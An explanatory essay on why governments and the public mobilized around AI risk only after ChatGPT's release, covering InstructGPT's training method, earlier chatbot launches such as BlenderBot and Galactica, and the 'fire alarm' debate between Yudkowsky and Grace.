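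In the United States, Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI delivered its final report, of more than 700 pages, in March 2021. The commission argued that the country was unprepared for competition with China, and called for far more research money, more chip factories and more technical staff in government. It also discussed AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks, and wanted humans to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of its headline recommendations was about large language models.

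Britain made the clearest official statement about loss of control. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 says the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, and that concern about it is not confined to the fringes of the field. Such a statement from a government was unusual at the time. But most of the strategy was about investment, skills and helping businesses use AI, and the government set up no dedicated body to deal with the risk until 2023.

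China moved fastest to regulate generated text. In January 2022 its internet regulator published draft rules on "deep synthesis", which covered machine-written text as well as fake images and voices. It issued the final version five days before ChatGPT came out. The rules required providers to label certain kinds of generated content and police illegal material, and were about disinformation and control of the internet. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had similar concerns in 2021, when they tested how well GPT-3 could write propaganda.

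### The reaction of 2023

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause work for six months on training any system stronger than GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. In April the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models, with an initial £100 million. In May, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should consider licensing the most capable models. Two weeks later he, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei and Russell testified to the same subcommittee in July. In November, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced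 models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

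## Why did broad mobilization wait for ChatGPT?

ChatGPT was probably the first language model that almost anyone could try for free and find useful straight away. This explains the surge of public attention fairly well, but less of what governments did in 2023. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March of that year, and eminent scientists began warning about extinction soon afterwards. Fear of looking foolish, the pandemic and luck may also have affected the timing.

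### How OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow requests

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows requests. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, and trained the model in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
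2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training software made high-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it needed no new human ratings.

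For any two answers to the same prompt, the reward model's error in the second step is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r_w is the score for the answer the contractor preferred, and r_l is the score for the other one. The function σ turns the difference between them into a predicted probability that a contractor would choose the preferred answer. If that answer scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is only 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Four answers make six pairs, so 33,000 prompts yielded at least 198,000 training comparisons.

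In the third step, the training software tries to maximise

reward − β log(p_new / p_old)

where p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to its answer, p_old is the probability that the model from the first step gives to the same answer, and β sets how much the difference matters. The second part is a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. Without it, the model could learn to write strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary next-token prediction, because the new training had lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests.

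Raters preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, raters chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%). InstructGPT was not noticeably less biased than GPT-3.

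The main raters were the contractors whose preferences had shaped InstructGPT, so their ratings could have been biased in its favor. But a separate group who had produced none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate. The result also held for prompts that customers had originally written for GPT-3.

This work also suggests why many experts underestimated how much the public would like these models. About 57% of the customers' prompts were requests for open-ended writing or ideas. Only about 18% were for classification or question answering, the tasks that are easiest to score automatically and that dominate academic tests. A researcher who looked only at those tests would have learned little about most of what customers wanted.

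Most of the prompts came from people trying early versions of InstructGPT through the API, because users of the ordinary GPT-3 seldom typed plain instructions. OpenAI therefore gathered some of the material it needed to build ChatGPT during the quiet years after GPT-3.

### What ChatGPT added

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" that ran in a web browser. OpenAI built it from a successor to GPT-3 that had finished training early that year, using almost the same method as InstructGPT. The main addition was training on conversations. Contractors wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they ranked alternative replies from chats with the model. Users could now ask a follow-up question or correct a misunderstanding instead of rewriting the whole prompt.

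OpenAI's announcement compares how InstructGPT and ChatGPT responded to a trick request to tell the user about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus had been very excited to visit. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then offered to imagine how he would have reacted to the country. OpenAI chose this example to show its product at its best, but the announcement also warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers.

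### What happened when earlier releases met some of the same conditions

Instruction tuning, open access, free use, a chat window and sensational publicity all existed before November 2022. If one of them was present and no lasting surge of attention followed, it was not enough by itself, though it could still have been necessary.

OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The API already offered early instruction-tuned models, and people could type prompts into a web page called the Playground without writing a program. This access led to no lasting rise in public interest, but OpenAI was selling the API to developers, and members of the public had little reason to look for it.

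Altman expected one of those developers to build a popular chatbot. In an interview quoted by Tech Monitor, he says OpenAI had had the model "for about ten months" and "I thought someone would build it". His account slightly overstates what developers had, because ChatGPT received dialogue training that the older API models lacked, and OpenAI had released a better instruction-following model only days before ChatGPT. People who compared the models at the time disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's ability was new. Some experienced GPT-3 users found that they had underestimated it because they had never been good at writing prompts for it.

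In June 2022 Blake Lemoine said that Google's LaMDA could think and feel like a human child (Prater 2022, *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*). *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that he also took his concerns about Google's treatment of the chatbot to a member of the House Judiciary Committee. No wider movement to deal with AI risk followed, even though the story had reached both the newspapers and Congress.

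The public could not try LaMDA, so readers had to trust either Lemoine or the experts. Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that AI researchers agreed he was wrong. His case therefore shows that headlines about a chatbot were not enough to cause broad mobilization. It is weak evidence of how people would have reacted to a warning about loss of control from a scientist respected in the field.

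On 5 August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a free chatbot, online for American adults (Meta AI, 2022). It had 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3, and could search the internet, which ChatGPT could not do at first. Journalists soon found its faults. CNN reported that it had called itself "alive" and "human" and claimed that Donald Trump was still president (Thorbecke, 2022). Meta defended the release and noted that, of the replies users rated, they had flagged only 0.11% as inappropriate.

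BlenderBot's first days were more successful than they look. It had 70,000 conversations in about three days, or roughly 23,000 a day. ChatGPT gained about a million users in five days, by OpenAI's account, or 200,000 a day. That is nearly nine times as many, but BlenderBot was available only in the United States. If about one in nine of ChatGPT's first users were American, the two chatbots started at a similar pace there, although this comparison treats conversations and users as equivalent.

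ChatGPT kept drawing people and grew to an estimated 100 million users by January, a number BlenderBot never came close to. Meta had trained BlenderBot to hold pleasant conversations and told users it was for research and entertainment. People could use ChatGPT for work, from fixing computer code to writing homework essays. To draw that many people, a free chatbot evidently also had to be good at something they needed.

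On 15 November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, and encouraged everyone to try it. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) describe its output as "alarmingly plausible nonsense" in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. Meta took the demo down after three days of intense criticism. The developers thanked people for trying Galactica and said that researchers could still use the models, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

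Galactica is the best test of explanations based on timing, because Meta withdrew it less than two weeks before ChatGPT came out. The pandemic, the economy and general public interest in AI can hardly have changed much in between. Differences between the two products, or in how the companies handled them, must have mattered more.

Galactica and ChatGPT both stated falsehoods fluently, so accuracy cannot fully explain why they were received differently. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for scientific knowledge, where false statements defeat the purpose, and withdrew it when people complained. OpenAI called ChatGPT a preview, listed its faults in advance and kept it online. Galactica also had no time to spread by word of mouth, so nobody knows whether it would have found an audience.

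OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 2, came closest to being a popular AI product before ChatGPT. It had more than 1.5 million users when OpenAI ended its waiting list in September 2022, and more than 3 million by early November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Searches about AI had started to rise that summer. So an easy-to-use AI system with striking results did attract attention before ChatGPT. Its popularity did not lead governments to act on AI risk, but they had only a few months to respond, and images may have seemed less threatening than a machine that could write and argue.

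| Release | What it shared with ChatGPT | What it lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 API without a waiting list, November 2021 | Open sign-up, instruction tuning | Chat window, appeal to non-developers | No lasting public surge |
| Lemoine's claims about LaMDA, June 2022 | Headlines about a chatbot | Public access, support from experts | Wide coverage, but experts rejected the claim |
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Free chat window, large model | Usefulness, access outside the United States | 70,000 conversations in three days, bad press |
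| DALL·E 2, September 2022 | Open sign-up, striking results | Text and conversation | 3 million users, some rise in searches about AI |
| Galactica, November 2022 | Free public demonstration, fluent text | Chat window, more than three days online | Meta withdrew it |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | – | – | An estimated 100 million users in two months |

No single condition was enough. ChatGPT probably succeeded because it combined a capable, instruction-tuned model with a free chat window. Nobody had released that combination before, so there is no earlier case to test this explanation on. Each comparison also rests on one product, which differed from ChatGPT in more than one way.

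Other laboratories could have tried the combination sooner. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the launch that DeepMind had built Sparrow, a chatbot that also learned from human feedback, but had decided not to release it for safety reasons. Google had LaMDA in a limited test, and Anthropic was keeping Claude for research. The public therefore reacted late partly because cautious developers had not opened their chatbots to general use.

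Firsthand use of ChatGPT cannot explain all of the public's worry either, since Pew found that only 14% of American adults had tried it by March 2023. Most people whose opinion of AI changed that year had probably heard about chatbots before using one, if they used one at all.

### Were people waiting for a fire alarm?

Some people in AI safety had long expected society to react slowly for social reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

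Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking panicky. Each tried to seem calm while watching the others, who were doing the same. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is usually a false alarm and is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

According to Yudkowsky, no advance in AI will work like that before AGI arrives, for several reasons:

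- People can explain away any success. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, they learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.
- Researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels. Work at the frontier always feels hard, so this feeling gives no warning.
- Experts are often confident about the distant future without having a model of it. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI would certainly not do within two years. After a silence, only two of them ventured an answer.

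GPT-3 fits Yudkowsky's theory in one respect, which is that people could explain it away. Gwern saw it as evidence that a very large change was coming, while most language researchers saw an unreliable text generator. But the theory also requires that people were more worried than they admitted, and the evidence for that is mixed. Only 17% of language researchers in the 2022 survey thought that scaling would be enough, so many of them sincerely disagreed with Gwern. But 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war this century, so some worry may have gone unspoken.

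Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, accepts in a September 2021 essay that people hide their fear, but doubts that they are waiting for an alarm. She points out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths store in England burned in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, where customers had been unusually unwilling to leave. Some reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

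Grace thinks groups usually recognize a danger gradually. Evidence builds up, discussion gets more serious, and a few brave people speak up early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for the next person. Fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it. Yudkowsky advises people to act now because no alarm will come, whereas Grace advises them to correct for the bias this fear creates and make it easier for others to voice concern.

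Events since 2021 fit Grace's account of specialists well. The number of technical safety groups was already growing fast in 2021 and 2022, without any alarm. Concern about AI among the American public, however, was flat until December 2022 and then rose 14 points in less than eight months. Grace had allowed for this, writing that an event could speed things up if it made everyone aware that worrying was acceptable.

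Experts went on disagreeing about whether AGI was near after ChatGPT's release, so it was not the alarm that Yudkowsky had in mind. He had written that some scientists would accept that AGI was close once an AI seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation", by which point he thought AGI would already exist. A commenter under his essay later asked whether ChatGPT counted. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, conversation and art among the feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, and notes that machines achieved them without convincing most people that it was imminent.

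Yudkowsky was right that people would keep disagreeing about how soon AGI would come, but politicians and executives needed less agreement than his argument suggests. By the summer of 2023 they were discussing extinction in public. Another of Grace's ideas about fire alarms may explain why. An alarm gives cautious people something to point to besides their own judgement. An official who worried about language models in 2021 would have had to defend a graph of prediction errors, but by 2023 could mention a program that colleagues had tried or read about. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it changed officials' behaviour.

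### Did the pandemic distract people?

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2022, Gwern thought the pandemic partly explained why so few people knew what the best AI could do. Gwern had avoided reading about COVID-19 after January 2020 to concentrate on AI, and thought nearly everyone else had done the opposite. A chip shortage also kept many researchers and hobbyists from using recent hardware.

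The pandemic surely took up a lot of officials' time and might account for a missed opportunity in 2020, but it is a poor explanation for the whole delay. GPT-3 demonstrations still spread widely in July 2020, and people found plenty of time for cryptocurrency in 2021. By the summer of 2022, when the Lemoine story broke and BlenderBot came out, most Western countries had lifted their restrictions.

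Another part of Gwern's explanation has held up better. Most people judged AI by the free products they used, such as automatic captions and voice assistants, which were years behind the best models. Gwern described the gap between Google's PaLM and Alexa as "vast", and the release of ChatGPT immediately closed much of it.

### Was it luck?

OpenAI did not expect the reaction to ChatGPT. When an interviewer asked Altman in January 2023 why ChatGPT and DALL·E had surprised people so much, he replied "I genuinely don't know", according to the transcript *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023). Tech Monitor quotes him as saying that he could see why DALL·E surprised people but was "genuinely confused why ChatGPT did". He said that GPT-3 had been available for almost three years and that the step from there to ChatGPT should have been predictable. He had expected about a tenth of the hype and a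 tenth of the users, and wanted to work out why he had been "miscalibrated".

His colleagues were just as puzzled. Futurism reported that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said "We don't know" when asked what was driving ChatGPT's popularity. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2023), employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. That was a sensible guess, given that BlenderBot had 70,000 conversations in three days.

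Gwern now calls ChatGPT's launch a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. He thinks such moments are impossible to predict, partly because people don't know in advance what will convince them. With slightly different luck, broad mobilization might not have come until GPT-4 or a later chatbot whose personality convinced people.

OpenAI's surprise at ChatGPT's success is not strong evidence that the success was luck, however. The staff had used these models every day for years, so they could not easily imagine how ChatGPT would strike someone who had never seen one. Altman, for example, was comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3, while most users could compare it only with assistants like Alexa.

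Luck probably had more effect on when a chatbot became popular than on whether one did. Meta tried twice in the second half of 2022 to interest the public in a language model, and at least three other laboratories had chatbots they could have released. If ChatGPT had failed, another chatbot would probably have succeeded within a year or two. The timing still matters for the history of AI safety, because a success in early 2021 would have given governments almost two more years to respond.

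Bareis puts more weight on people who deliberately created hype, including company leaders and well-known technology figures, with help from a press that enjoyed the spectacle. This may describe how excitement grew in 2023, but it does not explain how the excitement began. Meta promoted Galactica and it failed, while OpenAI launched ChatGPT so quietly that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice. Bareis also studied only a case in which the hype worked. Comparing it with products that companies promoted just as hard but that failed would better show how much the promotion contributed.

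### Did GPT-4 and the scientists matter more?

ChatGPT may have caused public interest in chatbots but not government action on extreme risks. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The pause letter, Britain's taskforce, Altman's Senate testimony and the statement on extinction all followed by the end of May. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected scientists in the field, left Google in May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and then signed the statement. None of these things happened in the three and a half months between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

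An AI researcher writing in The Conversation just after the extinction statement says GPT-3 had many of the same abilities as ChatGPT. He and others wrote papers about those abilities in 2020 and 2021 "and the world carried on as always". In his account, ChatGPT then made the technology easy to try, and fear of extinction grew in March, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 on the day the pause letter came out. He thinks the fear was exaggerated, and notes that large AI companies stood to gain from licences that would hold back smaller competitors.

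GPT-4 was also harder for experts to dismiss because it solved many problems that critics had used to show the limits of GPT-3. The pause letter called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Several facts suggest that ChatGPT, rather than GPT-4, prompted the broad mobilization. Headlines about chatbots had more than tripled between December and February, and Google had already announced Bard, so both the attention and the race between companies came before GPT-4. Some talk of catastrophe also came before it. On 26 January 2023, Fortune reported Sam Altman's view that if AI goes badly it is "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023). In February he called the move to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history.

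Governments also take months to act, so Britain's decision in April could easily have started with events in December. GPT-4 and the scientists' warnings got wide attention partly because of ChatGPT. Yudkowsky had been giving similar warnings for many years to far fewer people. If OpenAI had sold GPT-4 only to developers, as it had sold GPT-3, newspapers would probably have paid much less attention to a letter about it.

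Most likely, ChatGPT got the public talking about AI, and GPT-4 and the scientists' warnings then directed some of that attention to extreme risks. The first step is well supported, but the evidence for the second is mostly the order of events, and several possible causes fell within about ten weeks. The best opinion data can't separate them, because Pew asked Americans how concerned they were about AI in December 2022 and did not repeat the question until the end of July 2023.

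### What evidence would separate these causes?

| Possible main cause | What the evidence should show |
|---|---|
| Personal experience of ChatGPT | People who used it became more worried than similar people who had only read about it |
| Publicity about ChatGPT | Speeches and hearings about AI risk rose before 14 March 2023, including in countries where ChatGPT was unavailable |
| GPT-4 | Officials' concern rose after 14 March, and their papers cite what GPT-4 could do |
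| Warnings from scientists | Concern rose mainly after the letter or Hinton's departure, and officials cite the people who signed or spoke |
| Fear of embarrassment | Many officials and researchers were privately worried before November 2022 but kept quiet |
| The pandemic | Other new technologies also got unusually little attention in 2020 and 2021, and more as restrictions ended |

Researchers could fairly easily use public records to count legislators' remarks about AI each month, separating those about loss of control from those about bias and jobs. Internal documents would be more convincing, because a minister may react in May to a worry that began in December. For example, emails and briefing papers from before Britain set up its taskforce could show whether officials were responding to ChatGPT, GPT-4 or particular scientists.

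Private worry before November 2022 is harder to measure, because people interviewed now know how things turned out and may remember being more concerned than they were. Surveys and messages from the time would be better evidence. The role of luck is even harder to measure, because nobody can repeat ChatGPT's launch under the same conditions.
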